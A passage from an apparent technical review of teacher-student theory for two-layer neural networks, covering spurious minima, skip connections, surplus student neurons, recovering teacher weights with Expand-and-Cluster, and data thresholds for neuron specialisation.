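Each setting had ten teachers, with 50 students trained on each using 10,000 Gaussian inputs. A run succeeded if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. In almost every setting, students of the maximally dissimilar teachers succeeded most often and those of the minimally dissimilar teachers least often. The order was similar with tanh and with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Students succeeded less often as teachers with two inputs grew from 2 to 16 neurons, and more often as teachers with four neurons went from 2 to 16 inputs.

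Results were better for teachers that pull different students in different directions from the start. One could have expected the opposite, since similar teachers give every student a strong common signal.

Part of the advantage exists before training begins. With two teachers at an angle θ in the plane and two random students, the expected total overlap under the best matching is proportional to sin(θ/2), which is 0.17 at 20° and 1 at 180°. Among students of the same teacher, those with a higher initial overlap were more likely to succeed, but the initial overlap predicted one kind of failure no better than chance.

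At an interior minimum, every neuron's crease still passes through the data, but the network is stuck. The simplest example has two teacher neurons with opposite readouts, no biases, infinite Gaussian data, and student readouts always set to their best values. When the teacher neurons are perpendicular, both student neurons can settle on the same one and leave the other unmatched. If the two teacher readouts have the same sign, this landscape has no spurious minima.

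The other kind of failure depends on the data being finite. Training can push a ReLU neuron's crease past the outermost training point. The neuron is then either inactive on all the data and has zero gradient, or active on all of it and acts as a linear function. A neuron that is always active still receives a gradient, but if its readout has the wrong sign, the gradient can keep the crease outside the data.

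Sandbrink and colleagues traced this to a single student and a single teacher. With infinite data and ideal readouts, every path led to the teacher, though some creases first moved far from the origin. With a finite dataset and ordinary gradient flow, a crease that moves that far leaves the data and may not return. No student that began with the wrong readout sign matched the teacher.

The three kinds of teacher differ in their signs as well as their directions, so Sandbrink and colleagues also swapped the signs. Spread-out teachers with equal signs and clustered teachers with mixed signs both had success rates only slightly above the hardest kind. A high success rate therefore needs both diverse directions and diverse signs. In the failed runs, equal signs pushed neurons outside the data, while mixed signs produced more interior minima.

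This suggested making the readouts learn faster, so that a neuron's wrong sign has time to flip, and the hidden biases learn more slowly, so that its crease stays within the data for longer. Changing the learning rates in this way increased success for all three kinds of teacher, mainly by keeping more neurons inside the data. The reverse change lowered success. Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, did no better than gradient flow, so faster training alone isn't the remedy.

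The rates for the larger networks are less certain. Each run had up to four hours, and Sandbrink and colleagues counted every run that saved a result, whether or not it had converged, so slow runs could count as failures. They excluded runs that saved nothing. This matters less for the comparison between teachers, because the teachers rank in the same order in small networks.

### A trap at every width

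A student can have spurious minima however wide it is, although the results for perpendicular teachers might suggest otherwise. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, using a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU neurons. All its readouts are one, and its directions are at 0°, 150° and 240°. The population loss has a spurious minimum for every student width from three upwards. They checked the proof in Lean, a system for verifying mathematics by computer.

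For three students, the minimum lies extremely close to these values, where length means the neuron's input-weight length times its readout:

| Student direction | Length | Closest teacher | Alignment with it | Most opposite teacher | Alignment with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 190.1° | 1.39 | 150° | 0.76 | 0° | −0.98 |
| 319.9° | 1.00 | 0° | 0.77 | 150° | −0.98 |
| 65.4° | 0.60 | 0° | 0.42 | 240° | −1.00 |

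All three student neurons are nearly reversed copies of teacher neurons. The 17-neuron network failed in the same way, but here every neuron is reversed. This is possible because the teacher vectors nearly cancel. Their sum has length 0.52, so exactly reversing all three students gives an error of only 0.27, and small changes in angle and length reduce it to 0.0085, less than 2 per cent of the variance of the teacher's output. For 17 perpendicular teachers, the sum has length 4.1, and reversing every student would give an error of 17.

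To extend the trap to wider students, Zimmermann and colleagues split the third neuron into several copies that point in the same direction and whose lengths add up to the original's. This leaves the output unchanged, so it remains to check whether the copies can lower the loss by moving apart. That depends on a function F(u), which is proportional to the slope of the loss as a new neuron starts to grow in direction u. At the minimum, F is zero in the direction of each student neuron.

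Suppose the copies have lengths sⱼ and move to nearby angles θⱼ. Compared with a single neuron at their average angle, their loss is higher by a positive multiple of

Σ sⱼF(θⱼ) − (Σ sⱼ)F(average angle)

plus a term that can't be negative. If F curves upwards there, the average of F over the copies is at least F at their average angle, so the expression can't be negative either. F does curve upwards at the third student's direction, and moving the copies apart therefore never helps. One can split the neuron into three copies or three thousand, and the minimum remains.

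With perpendicular teachers, an added neuron can open a downhill route. The planar trap blocks that route only when every added neuron lies on top of an existing one. F is negative at 240°, the direction of the teacher that the third student reverses, so even a tiny neuron pointing there would grow and lower the loss. Wide students that start at random have neurons pointing in many directions, and some are likely to point where F is negative. Extra neurons can therefore make success much more common, and the simulations measure how often training still ends in a trap. Failure remains possible however many neurons are added, because the theorem proves that a trap exists at every width.

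The two results also concern different teachers. Safran and Shamir's search covered teachers with perpendicular directions, up to width 20, and three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another. Zimmermann and colleagues don't give the probability of reaching their trap, so wide networks could reach it very rarely.

They do prove two facts about where training can stop. With two inputs and positive lengths, a student at any point where the gradient vanishes has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons. At such a point, even a student with a thousand neurons could therefore have no more than six distinct directions when learning from this three-neuron teacher. For any number of inputs, at every local minimum with non-negative readouts, all student neurons that contribute to the output lie in the span of the teacher directions. So although these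 students miss individual directions, none of their contributing neurons lie outside the teacher subspace. The theorem concerns the population loss, and sampling noise could still move neurons out of the subspace.

### What a skip connection changes

A linear skip connection adds a term b·x to the network's output, so the input can affect the output without passing through the hidden neurons. The vector b is trained along with the other weights. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that adding this connection removes the planar trap.

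The reason is again that ReLU(z) = |z|/2 + z/2. When all the readouts are one, the mean squared error of an ordinary student splits into two parts:

error of the absolute-value parts + ¼ |Σwᵢ − Σvⱼ|²

Reversing a student neuron does not change the absolute-value mismatch, but it can greatly increase the linear mismatch. In the planar trap, the students fit the absolute-value parts almost perfectly, but moving closer would increase the linear mismatch. A trained skip connection can cancel that mismatch completely, leaving only the absolute-value mismatch. The students can then turn the remaining 5° to 10° and fit the teacher exactly.

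The theorem covers teachers that have positive readouts and directions lying in a plane, for any input dimension. If the student has a skip connection and is at least as wide as the teacher, every local minimum with non-negative student readouts has zero error. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the same is true when the directions don't lie in a plane, but their proof relies on the order of lines around a circle, which has no equivalent in higher dimensions. For finite data, they prove a weaker version that covers only minima that are the lowest point within a fixed distance, and only datasets close enough to Gaussian.

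In the example with 17 perpendicular teachers, a skip connection with b = v₁ would supply the missing x₁ exactly. Leaning the other 16 students would then not reduce the error, and the network would reach zero error with its first neuron still reversed. Because the skip connection can correct for a wrong sign, zero error guarantees the teacher directions only up to sign, as with the absolute-value activation.

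## Students with more neurons than the teacher

Extra neurons make it more likely that training matches every teacher direction. But a student with 50 neurons that has fitted a teacher with 10 has 40 more than it needs, and anyone who wants to read the teacher's directions from the student's weights has to work out what those 40 do.

### What surplus neurons can do at zero error

Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023), in *Expand-and-Cluster*, catalogue the neurons that an overparameterised student can contain once its error is zero. For a teacher with the single neuron ReLU(v·x), the main possibilities are:

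| Role | Example | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | ReLU(v·x) | v |
| Shared copy | 0.7 ReLU(v·x) + 0.3 ReLU(v·x) | v |
| Cancelling pair | 2 ReLU(u·x) − 2 ReLU(u·x) | any u |
| Linear pair | ReLU(u·x) − ReLU(−u·x), which equals u·x | u and −u, for any u |
| Constant neuron | ReLU(0·x + 1) | none |
| Vanished neuron | 0 · ReLU(u·x) | any u |

The rest of the network has to offset a constant neuron or a linear pair. The output bias can cancel the constant. A linear pair is useful when another neuron has learned the reverse of a teacher direction, because the pair can supply the missing linear term.

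Every teacher neuron still has at least one copy in the student, up to sign, but the copy can be hard to identify. Two student neurons that cancel each other can point in any direction, and their readouts can be larger than those of the copies. Minimizing the squared error doesn't remove such a pair, because the output is the same whether the readouts are 2 and −2 or 200 and −200.

A student neuron that matches no teacher neuron and has no partner is less of a problem. *Student Specialization in Deep Rectified Networks With Finite Width and Input Dimension* (Tian, 2019) shows that its readout must be zero if the gradient is zero on each training example individually. In a network with one output, the error is then zero wherever a student neuron with a non-zero readout is active. In that region, the teacher's function has a crease along each teacher neuron's hyperplane, and the student can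 reproduce a crease only with a neuron on the same hyperplane. So every teacher neuron whose crease crosses the region has a matching student neuron, up to sign. If a student neuron has a crease that the teacher lacks, other student neurons on the same hyperplane must cancel it, so a neuron without such partners must have a readout of zero.

Training can stop without meeting this condition. At the spurious minima of students as wide as the teacher, the gradient averages to zero over all the examples but isn't zero on every one. Tian also proves a version of the theorem for small gradients and finite data. If teacher and student have K neurons in total and the inputs have d dimensions, matching the directions to within ε takes on the order of K^(5/2)d³/ε examples, including slightly shifted copies of the original inputs. For 30 neurons, 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is about 50 billion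 examples, ignoring constant factors. The largest gradient the theorem allows is proportional to the teacher neuron's readout, so the theorem guarantees a match earlier in training for teacher neurons with large readouts than for those with small ones.

Tian's experiments needed far less data. With 10 teacher neurons and up to 100 student neurons, the student neurons whose outputs correlated poorly with every teacher neuron had small readouts. In a test with 20 teacher neurons of unequal strength, students that also had 20 neurons got stuck even after long training, while wider students matched more of the weak teacher neurons.

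Wider students also matched more of the neurons in a convolutional teacher trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Tian measured matching by the correlation between neurons' outputs, so matched neurons respond similarly to those photographs but may have different input weights.

### One gradient step into the teacher subspace

In *How does Gradient Descent Learn Features*, Zhou and Ge (2024) give a training procedure that provably recovers the teacher's directions, using weight decay to remove cancelling pairs. The teacher is a sum of ReLU neurons with readouts of either sign, and its directions span an r-dimensional subspace, where r is much smaller than d. The student has m ReLU neurons, an output bias and a linear skip connection. Before training, they subtract the mean and the best linear fit from the labels, which removes the degree-one signal that would pull all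 the neurons towards one direction.

The student's neurons start in pairs with the same input weights and opposite readouts, so its output is zero. The procedure then takes one gradient step, with the step size and the weight decay both set to 1. At these values weight decay removes the old input weights exactly, so the new ones come only from the gradient of the error. They are approximately

wᵢ ≈ c aᵢ H w̄ᵢ, with H = Σ aⱼ* vⱼvⱼᵀ

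Here w̄ᵢ is the neuron's starting direction, aᵢ is its starting readout, aⱼ* is the readout of teacher neuron j, and c is a constant.

The product H w̄ᵢ is Σ aⱼ*(vⱼ·w̄ᵢ)vⱼ, a weighted sum of the teacher directions, so a single step puts every neuron almost entirely inside the teacher subspace. For the teacher ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂), H keeps the first two coordinates and sets the rest to zero. A neuron in 1,000 dimensions that starts in the direction (0.02, −0.03, …) then points along (0.55, −0.83, 0, …, 0) or its opposite. Because the initial values 0.02 and −0.03 were random, the neuron's direction within the plane is random too.

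Zhou and Ge build here on Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi's *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022). Up to a constant, H is the average over all inputs of the teacher's Hessian with respect to its input. The step fails to find part of the subspace if H is zero there, which can happen when the readouts have different signs. An example is

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) − ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2)

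This teacher's four directions are all different, but the positive and negative parts of H cancel, for the same reason that rotating a pair of squaring neurons doesn't change their output. The theorem excludes such teachers by requiring H to have rank r.

The student must be wide enough that at least one of its random directions is close to each teacher direction, because the later stages need such a neuron. Ignoring sign, a random direction is within 10° of a given one with probability 1 in 9 in two dimensions, 1 in 66 in three, and about 1 in 27 million in ten. The required width therefore grows exponentially with r but hardly depends on the input dimension d, since the first step has already removed the irrelevant directions.

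### A convex fit and a shrinking penalty

The next stage keeps the neurons' directions fixed and adjusts the readouts, the output bias and the skip connection to minimise

error + λ Σ |aᵢ| |wᵢ|

where |wᵢ| is the length of neuron i's input weights. This problem is convex, so it has no spurious minima. The penalty tends to set many readouts to exactly zero, as in the lasso, a standard method for selecting variables in regression. Zhou and Ge then rescale every neuron so that its readout and its input weights have the same size, which doesn't change a ReLU network's output.

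In the last stage, gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, with weight decay of strength λ. Each time it converges, the procedure halves λ and runs gradient descent again. Seventeen halvings take λ from 0.1 to below 0.000001.

Weight decay adds (λ/2)(a² + |w|²) to the loss for each neuron. For a given contribution c = a|w|, this penalty is smallest when |a| = |w|, where it equals λ|c|. Suppose two neurons share the direction of a teacher neuron with readout 1 and contribute 3 and −2. Their combined output is correct, but their penalty is 5λ, while a single correct copy would have a penalty of λ. Shrinking both contributions by the same amount lowers the penalty without changing the output, so gradient descent can reduce the loss along a path where the squared error is constant. Weight decay doesn't merge copies with the same sign, because contributions of 0.7 and 0.3 have the same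 total penalty as a single contribution of 1.

The penalty also turns neurons towards the teacher. Suppose that two students lie on either side of a unit-length teacher, each at an angle of δ radians to it, and that their contributions add up to the teacher's vector. Their mean squared error is about δ³/(3π), and their penalty exceeds that of a perfectly aligned pair by about λδ²/2. Once δ is below roughly 3.1λ, the penalty turns the students towards the teacher more strongly than the error does.

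Zhou and Ge handle arbitrary arrangements of neurons with a dual certificate, a function η(u) of direction that equals 1 or −1 at each teacher direction, matching the sign of its readout, and lies strictly between −1 and 1 everywhere else. They construct η by averaging a neuron's output times a fixed function p(x) over inputs, so any two networks that compute the same function have the same sum Σ cᵢη(uᵢ), where cᵢ is the contribution of neuron i and uᵢ is its direction. For the teacher, this sum equals the total size of its readouts. Because η is smaller in size in other directions, a student with contributions there needs a larger total to reach the same sum, and so has a higher penalty. The four-neuron student that fitted ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) with a linear pair has a total of 4.8, compared with the teacher's 2.

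The penalty has to shrink because it also biases the fit. For a single aligned student without a skip connection, the error plus the penalty is (1 − c)²/2 + λc, which is lowest at c = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1, the student has the right direction but only 90 per cent of the right size. Lowering λ in small steps keeps the network close to the best solution for each new value, as the proof requires.

The theorem assumes Gaussian inputs, a minimum angle between any two teacher directions, and an H of rank r. With enough neurons, the procedure then reaches any desired error ε with high probability, in a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε, d and m. As ε goes to zero, every student neuron either lines up with a teacher direction, up to sign, or vanishes. The required width depends only on the teacher. If the procedure trained only the readouts once the neurons were in the teacher subspace, the student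 would need more and more neurons as ε got smaller.

The adjusted labels, the paired start, the single large step, the convex fit and the schedule for λ all differ from ordinary training. Only the last stage is gradient descent on all the weights. Zhou and Ge use the convex fit because nobody has proved that training both layers together starting from the subspace would reach a low loss. They state the theorem for the population loss and note that standard arguments extend it to a polynomial number of examples.

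### Students that share a teacher

Zhou, Ge and Jin don't need weight decay, because their absolute-value neurons have non-negative readouts and so can't cancel each other. They prove that once the loss falls below a threshold, gradient descent reduces it to zero. At zero loss, every student neuron with non-zero weights is aligned with a teacher neuron. The threshold depends on the teacher network but not on the number of student neurons.

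Reaching the threshold can require a very wide student. If the student neurons start in random directions and a fit adjusts only their lengths, the number required grows exponentially with d. If they start inside the teacher subspace, it grows exponentially only with the number of teacher neurons. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) shows that with infinitely many neurons covering every direction, if gradient flow converges, it converges to a global optimum. The result doesn't establish how many neurons would be enough in practice.

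Sharing also makes the loss a worse guide to the directions. With two students on either side of a ReLU teacher, each can be much further from the teacher than a single student with the same error:

| Mean squared error | Angle of a single student | Angle of each of two students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.2° | 25° |
| 0.0001 | 0.81° | 5.6° |
| 0.000001 | 0.08° | 1.2° |

The pair has such a low error because its two weight vectors add up to the teacher's, so its output is exactly right whenever both students are active or both are inactive. It is wrong only in the thin wedge of inputs where one is active and the other is not, and the output there is small.

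This also slows the end of training. A single student's error is proportional to δ², so the slope is proportional to δ and each halving of the angle takes the same time. The pair's error is proportional to δ³ and its slope to δ², so each halving takes twice as long as the one before. The angle therefore falls as 1/t and the error as 1/t³, so reducing the error a thousandfold makes the run ten times as long. *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) proves that the error falls at exactly this rate when one ReLU teacher has two or more students, whereas a single student converges exponentially fast.

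Zhu, Liu and Cevher (2025), in *How Gradient Descent Balances Features*, extend the 1/T³ rate, where T is the number of gradient steps, to several perpendicular teachers of equal length. The students are ReLU neurons with readouts of one and tiny initial weights. Each must start clearly aligned with exactly one teacher and almost perpendicular to the others, and every teacher must have a fair share of the students. They prove that each student turns towards its nearest teacher, grows along it and then converges. Students that share a teacher end up within a factor of four of equal lengths, even without weight decay. This is because aligned students receive the same gradient and grow by the same amount, which makes the small differences in their initial lengths unimportant.

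The alignment step in Zhu and colleagues' proof is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that very small ReLU students collapse onto the average of the teachers. Suppose two perpendicular teachers, v₁ and v₂, have length one, and a very short student points exactly along v₁. Zhu and colleagues' gradient formula gives the student a pull of 0.66 along v₁ and 0.25 along v₂, so it should turn away from v₁. Their proof needs the student to stay almost perpendicular to the other teachers, which this pull would prevent.

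In the simulations, with two or four teachers and 12 to 40 students in 100 dimensions, the students aligned and the loss fell roughly as 1/T³. However, the students would end up the same way if they had first collapsed onto the average and then separated. It is safer to rely on the grouping and the 1/T³ rate only once each student is close to a teacher.

Extra width can still save time earlier in training. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) reports that wider students converged in fewer steps in experiments with depth-three networks. It also derives a lower bound on how much one extra neuron raises the chance of starting near a global minimum. So a wide student may reach a moderate error sooner than a narrow one but take longer to recover the teacher's directions.

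When the labels are noisy, whether sharing helps depends on which layers are trained. According to the NeurIPS (2019) review summary, Goldt, Advani and colleagues found in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks in the teacher-student setup* (2019) that the final error rises with the student's width when only the first layer is trained. When both layers are trained, the error stays constant or falls, depending on the activation.

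Surplus neurons can help by averaging out some of the noise, which keeps each student neuron's weights moving slightly around the right values. If ten student neurons share a teacher neuron, each with a tenth of its readout, and their movements are independent, their combined output has a tenth of the variance of a single student neuron with the full readout. If the readouts are fixed, the network can't divide a teacher neuron's readout in this way or switch off a neuron it doesn't need, and each surplus neuron adds its own noise.

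### Pairs whose readouts keep growing

Two neurons can look like a cancelling pair and still matter to the output. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, describe pairs whose input weights become equal while their readouts grow towards plus and minus infinity. Let the input weights be w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ has length one, and let the readouts be a/(2ε) and −a/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the pair's output approaches a derivative:

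(a/2ε) [σ((w + εΔ)·x) − σ((w − εΔ)·x)] → a(Δ·x) σ′(w·x)

The limit is a gated linear unit, which multiplies a linear function of the input by a gate σ′(w·x). If the readouts don't sum exactly to zero, the pair also contributes an ordinary neuron in direction w.

Suppose that ε = 0.01, a = 1, w has length one and Δ is perpendicular to w. The two neurons then have an alignment of 0.9998 and readouts of 50 and −50. Anyone who merged them as duplicates would add the readouts, get zero and remove the gated unit from the network. The direction Δ matters as much to the output as w, but it appears only in the tiny difference between the two weight vectors.

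Martinelli and colleagues found these pairs in a substantial share of networks trained from ordinary random starts, and more often when the target was rougher. The losses were similar to those at ordinary minima. They also found groups of more than two such neurons, and pairs in every hidden layer of deeper networks. Their main targets were the logarithm of a polynomial and random smooth functions, so the results don't show how often this happens to a student that could copy its teacher exactly.

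In one small example, the teacher has two S-shaped neurons with biases, and the student has two without. The student fits best in the limit where some of its parameters grow without bound, because its two neurons then act as a gated unit, which makes up for the missing biases better than any pair with finite parameters can.

A run in such a channel is easy to mistake for one that has converged, because the slope of the loss shrinks in proportion to ε³ as the readouts grow. Even accurate solvers never got 1/ε beyond a few hundred. Ordinary gradient descent stops earlier because the loss becomes sharply curved in other directions, and the smallest ε it can reach is proportional to the square root of its step size.

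Weight decay also limits the size of the readouts. Suppose the loss is hε² above its limiting value. The penalty on the two readouts is about λa²/(4ε²), so the loss plus the penalty is lowest when ε⁴ = λa²/(4h). With a = h = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the readouts stop growing at about 7 and −7.

### Recovering the teacher from several students

Every accurate student contains the teacher's directions, but the directions of stray neurons and cancelling pairs vary between training runs. The Expand-and-Cluster method uses this difference to find the teacher's neurons even when their number is unknown.

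1. Increase the student's width until training reaches almost zero error.
2. Train several students of that width from different random starts.
3. Pool all their first-layer neurons and group those with similar input weights, ignoring sign where the activation leaves it undetermined.
4. Keep the groups that contain neurons from many students and agree closely in direction, and replace each group with a single neuron.
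5. Fit any missing linear part, then fine-tune the smaller network.

For deeper networks, the method recovers one layer at a time, training new students on the outputs of the layer it has just recovered.

Martinelli and colleagues tested the method on 150 artificial teachers with two to eight neurons, many with parallel creases that make them hard to learn. The method recovered 118 of these teachers from students four times as wide. The recovered networks had exactly the right number of neurons in 111 cases and at most four too many in the other seven. For one teacher with four neurons and four inputs, none of 20 students with four neurons reached zero error, but the method recovered the teacher exactly from students with eight or more. Extra width helped less when the teacher had at least as many neurons as inputs.

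They also used teachers trained to classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits) or FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). The students were four times as wide as their teachers. The alignments below are averages over the recovered neurons.

| Images | Activation | Teacher neurons | Recovered neurons per teacher neuron | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Softplus plus sigmoid | 256 | 1.008 | 0.9998 |
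| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 1.12 | 0.9995 |
| FashionMNIST | Softplus | 64 | 1.28 | 0.9985 |
| CIFAR-10 | Softplus plus sigmoid | 64 | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 1.92 | 0.998 |

The alignments are excellent in every row, but the number of neurons isn't always right. For the ReLU teacher on CIFAR-10, the method returned about 123 neurons instead of 64. Almost half were surplus, and someone who didn't know the teacher would have no simple way to identify them.

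For a tanh teacher trained on MNIST, several standard pruning methods, which shrink a network by deleting weights or neurons, failed to reach both the right size and a low error. Expand-and-Cluster achieved both, and five students were enough to keep surplus neurons below about 10 per cent. It also recovered a teacher trained on digits from that teacher's responses to pictures of clothing, so the students don't need the teacher's own training images.

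The method needs the teacher's numerical outputs, not just its predicted class. It also needs students with extremely low errors, and training them requires much more computation as networks grow. This is why Martinelli and colleagues have so far applied it only to small networks.

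## How much data alignment needs

Much of the theory so far uses the population loss or assumes an unlimited supply of fresh examples. With a fixed dataset, many student networks can fit the examples well without matching any teacher neuron. Learning the direction of a single neuron requires a number of examples at least proportional to the input dimension d. A network with k hidden neurons has dk input weights, and its neurons can align with individual teacher neurons only once the number of examples n is comparable to dk.

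### Few aligned students against many unaligned ones

A teacher with k = 10 neurons and d = 500 inputs has 5,000 input weights. The chance that a random weight vector has an alignment of at least m with a given teacher neuron is roughly (1 − m²)^(d/2), so the chance that all k student neurons are this well aligned is roughly (1 − m²)^(dk/2). For m = 0.5, this is about 10⁻³¹². Allowing any of the 3.6 million ways to pair student neurons with teacher neurons raises the chance only to about 10⁻³⁰⁶.

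Aligned students are rare, but they fit the labels better. The balance between the two effects is easiest to see for Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with a little random noise at every step. After a long enough run, it visits each student with a probability proportional to exp(−β × training loss), where β is large when the noise is weak. Adding up these probabilities for all students with alignment m, taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of weights gives, up to a constant,

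S(m) = ½ ln(1 − m²) − β(n/dk) ε(m)

where ε(m) is half the mean squared error of such a student. The logarithm measures how rare the aligned students are, and the other term measures how badly they fit. The total probability is exp(dk × S), so with 5,000 weights even a difference of 0.01 in S makes one group of students e⁵⁰ times as likely as another.

If n is only proportional to d, the factor n/dk shrinks as the network gets wider. The error then hardly counts, and the unaligned students win by sheer number. Once n is comparable to dk, both terms have the same size and the aligned students can win. (This simple form uses the population error in place of the training error, which is accurate only when the noise is strong and n is correspondingly large.)

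When the labels are noisy, a separate argument gives the same scaling for any learning method. Picking out students with an alignment of 0.5 from all the others takes about 1,040 bits, and an alignment of 0.9 takes about 5,990. Noise limits how many bits each label can supply. For a ReLU teacher with output variance 0.34 and noise variance 0.1, the limit is 1.07 bits per label, so no method could reach an alignment of 0.5 with fewer than about 970 examples, or 0.9 with fewer than about 5,600.

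### Gradual and abrupt alignment

The formula for S also explains why alignment can appear in two different ways. Suppose that the network has many neurons but far fewer than it has inputs, that its output is divided by √k, and that the student's weight vectors are as long as the teacher's. A student can match the degree-one part of the teacher by getting the sum of its weight vectors right. This fixes only d of the dk weights, so it costs almost nothing. What remains of the error is

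ε(m) = Σ (μⱼ²/j!)(1 − mʲ), summed over degrees j of two and higher

For ReLU, the degree-two coefficient is 0.080, so a small alignment m changes S by about (0.080βn/dk − 0.5)m². The change is negative when βn/dk is below 6.3 and positive above it. The best alignment therefore grows smoothly from zero once βn/dk passes 6.3, which physicists call a continuous transition.

The S-shaped activation erf(z/√2) has no degree-two term, so its gain from a small alignment m is proportional to m³. The penalty is still m²/2, which exceeds the gain near zero however much data there is. S is therefore lower for a slightly aligned student than for an unaligned one, and only a strongly aligned student can have a higher S. In this approximation, a second peak of S appears at m ≈ 0.6 when βn/dk reaches 61, and it becomes higher than the unaligned peak when βn/dk reaches 69, where m ≈ 0.75. The transition is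 abrupt because the typical alignment jumps from zero to this value.

Between 61 and 69, the aligned state is metastable, meaning it is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Above 69, the unaligned state is metastable instead. A network that starts in the unaligned state can stay there for a very long time, because it would have to pass through worse states to reach the aligned one. More data makes the aligned state more favourable but doesn't remove this barrier.

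### Ten hidden neurons and 500 inputs

Pérez Ortiz and colleagues calculated these transitions more accurately, using the replica method from statistical physics, and compared the results with training. Their simulated teacher and student both have 10 hidden neurons and 500 inputs. The readouts are all fixed at one, so the student learns only its 5,000 input weights and an output bias that keeps the average output correct.

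Their theory tracks two quantities. One is the alignment of each student neuron with its matched teacher. The other is the agreement between matching neurons in two students that the Langevin distribution produces independently. Together they separate three states:

| State | Alignment with individual teachers | Agreement between two students |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation-symmetric | None | None |
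| Memorising | None | Yes |
| Specialised | Yes | Yes |

In the permutation-symmetric state, every student neuron is equally correlated with every teacher neuron, so exchanging two neurons gives an equally typical student. When n is only proportional to d, this state is the only solution to the equations.

The three states are easiest to tell apart for the squaring activation. With β = 10 and a weight decay of 0.1, the symmetric state is the only solution up to about 0.7 examples per weight, or 3,500 examples. The memorising and specialised states both appear at that threshold, and above it the specialised state has the highest total probability.

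For the squaring teacher, the threshold of 0.7 shows when there is enough data to recover the function and subspace, but not the individual directions. A squaring network and its rotated copies fit the labels equally well and have the same weight decay penalty. The rotations of ten neurons have only 45 free angles, compared with 5,000 weights, so they barely affect the probability of each state. The equations can therefore describe the one copy that lines up with the teacher, even though a student picked at random from the copies would be rotated. Evidence about individual directions has to come from the other activations.

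Ordinary gradient descent from a random start reached the specialised state at about 2.3 examples per weight (11,500 examples) for ReLU and 2.5 (12,500 examples) for erf. Both ratios are well above those at which the specialised state takes over in theory. Without label noise, the best possible student has zero error from one example per weight onwards, because there are then at least as many equations as unknowns. Gradient descent therefore needed more than twice as much data as the task requires in principle.

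The two figures come from one dataset and a single gradient-descent run at each ratio, so they are rough. They also aren't directly comparable to the 0.7 for squaring, because the activation, noise level and weight decay differ.

Metastability probably explains at least part of the gap. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues also ran Langevin dynamics from the teacher's weights plus noise, which gave an initial alignment of about 0.82. For erf, these runs stayed specialised even at ratios where the specialised state was only metastable. Runs from random weights remained unaligned past the predicted transition and specialised only with more data.

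However, starting near the teacher can make the result look better than it is. At some low ratios, these runs had a lower error than the theoretical minimum for any student. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues attribute this to runs that were too short to remove the influence of their starting point.

The noise level also matters. At β = 10, ReLU had a continuous transition, as in the simple formula, but Pérez Ortiz and colleagues' theory predicts an abrupt one at very large β. *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* (2026) finds the same overall structure for very small and very large β, with the alignment growing continuously. The results may disagree because the 2026 paper describes only a symmetric and a specialised branch, whereas the abrupt jump in Pérez Ortiz and colleagues' theory starts from the memorising state.

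### Students that agree with each other but not with the teacher

When the noise and the weight decay are both weak, the student has to fit almost every label closely. Even when there is too little data to identify the teacher's directions, it can do this by adjusting its weights to the particular examples. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues call this state "memorising", by analogy with an older problem in which a network has to store random labels.

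Memorising students agree with each other even though they fail to recover the teacher's directions, because they share a dataset. The theory defines their agreement for two students sampled independently given the same inputs and labels, so both fit the same accidental patterns and learn the same directions.

Two students trained on separate datasets from the same teacher should not agree in this way. Rotations that leave the teacher's directions fixed don't change the distribution of Gaussian inputs. Outside the teacher subspace, each student's neurons are therefore equally likely to point in any direction, whatever the other student has learned. In the memorising state, the neurons aren't aligned with individual teachers inside the subspace either, so individual neurons in the two students should agree no more than by chance.

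This is a problem for anyone who checks features by retraining from a new random start. If a feature appears in both networks, it may come from the teacher or from the training examples the networks share. Training the second network on different examples from the same source would distinguish between these explanations.

Memorising also occurs in practice. With very weak noise, Langevin dynamics from random starts converged to the error and overlaps that the theory predicts for the memorising state. Gradient descent reached the same test error, although it has no noise and is not guaranteed to produce typical solutions.

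### Weight decay has to change with the amount of data

Strong weight decay prevents memorising because fitting every label closely would make the penalty too large. If the decay is too strong, it also prevents alignment. Pérez Ortiz and colleagues mapped this trade-off for an erf network with ten neurons and slightly noisy labels.

When there is too little data for even the best possible student to specialise, the symmetric and memorising states can both exist. The student has not recovered the teacher's directions in either state, but the symmetric state has the lower test error, and with little data it matches the best possible student. A large weight decay is therefore the best choice, because it keeps the student in the symmetric state.

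Once there is enough data to specialise, the best weight decay drops abruptly. It has to be small enough to let the student align but large enough to keep it out of the memorising state, where both gradient descent and Langevin dynamics easily get stuck. The best value is close to the boundary where the specialised state replaces the memorising one. Because the best value depends on dataset size, a weight decay tuned on a small dataset may prevent the student from aligning on a larger one.

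### Networks as wide as their input

All this assumes far fewer neurons than inputs. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose width is proportional to the input dimension d, so the number of weights grows as d². The student is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other method can have a lower average error. It is given the teacher's architecture, the distribution the teacher's weights were drawn from and the noise level, and it averages over all students, weighting each by its probability given the data.

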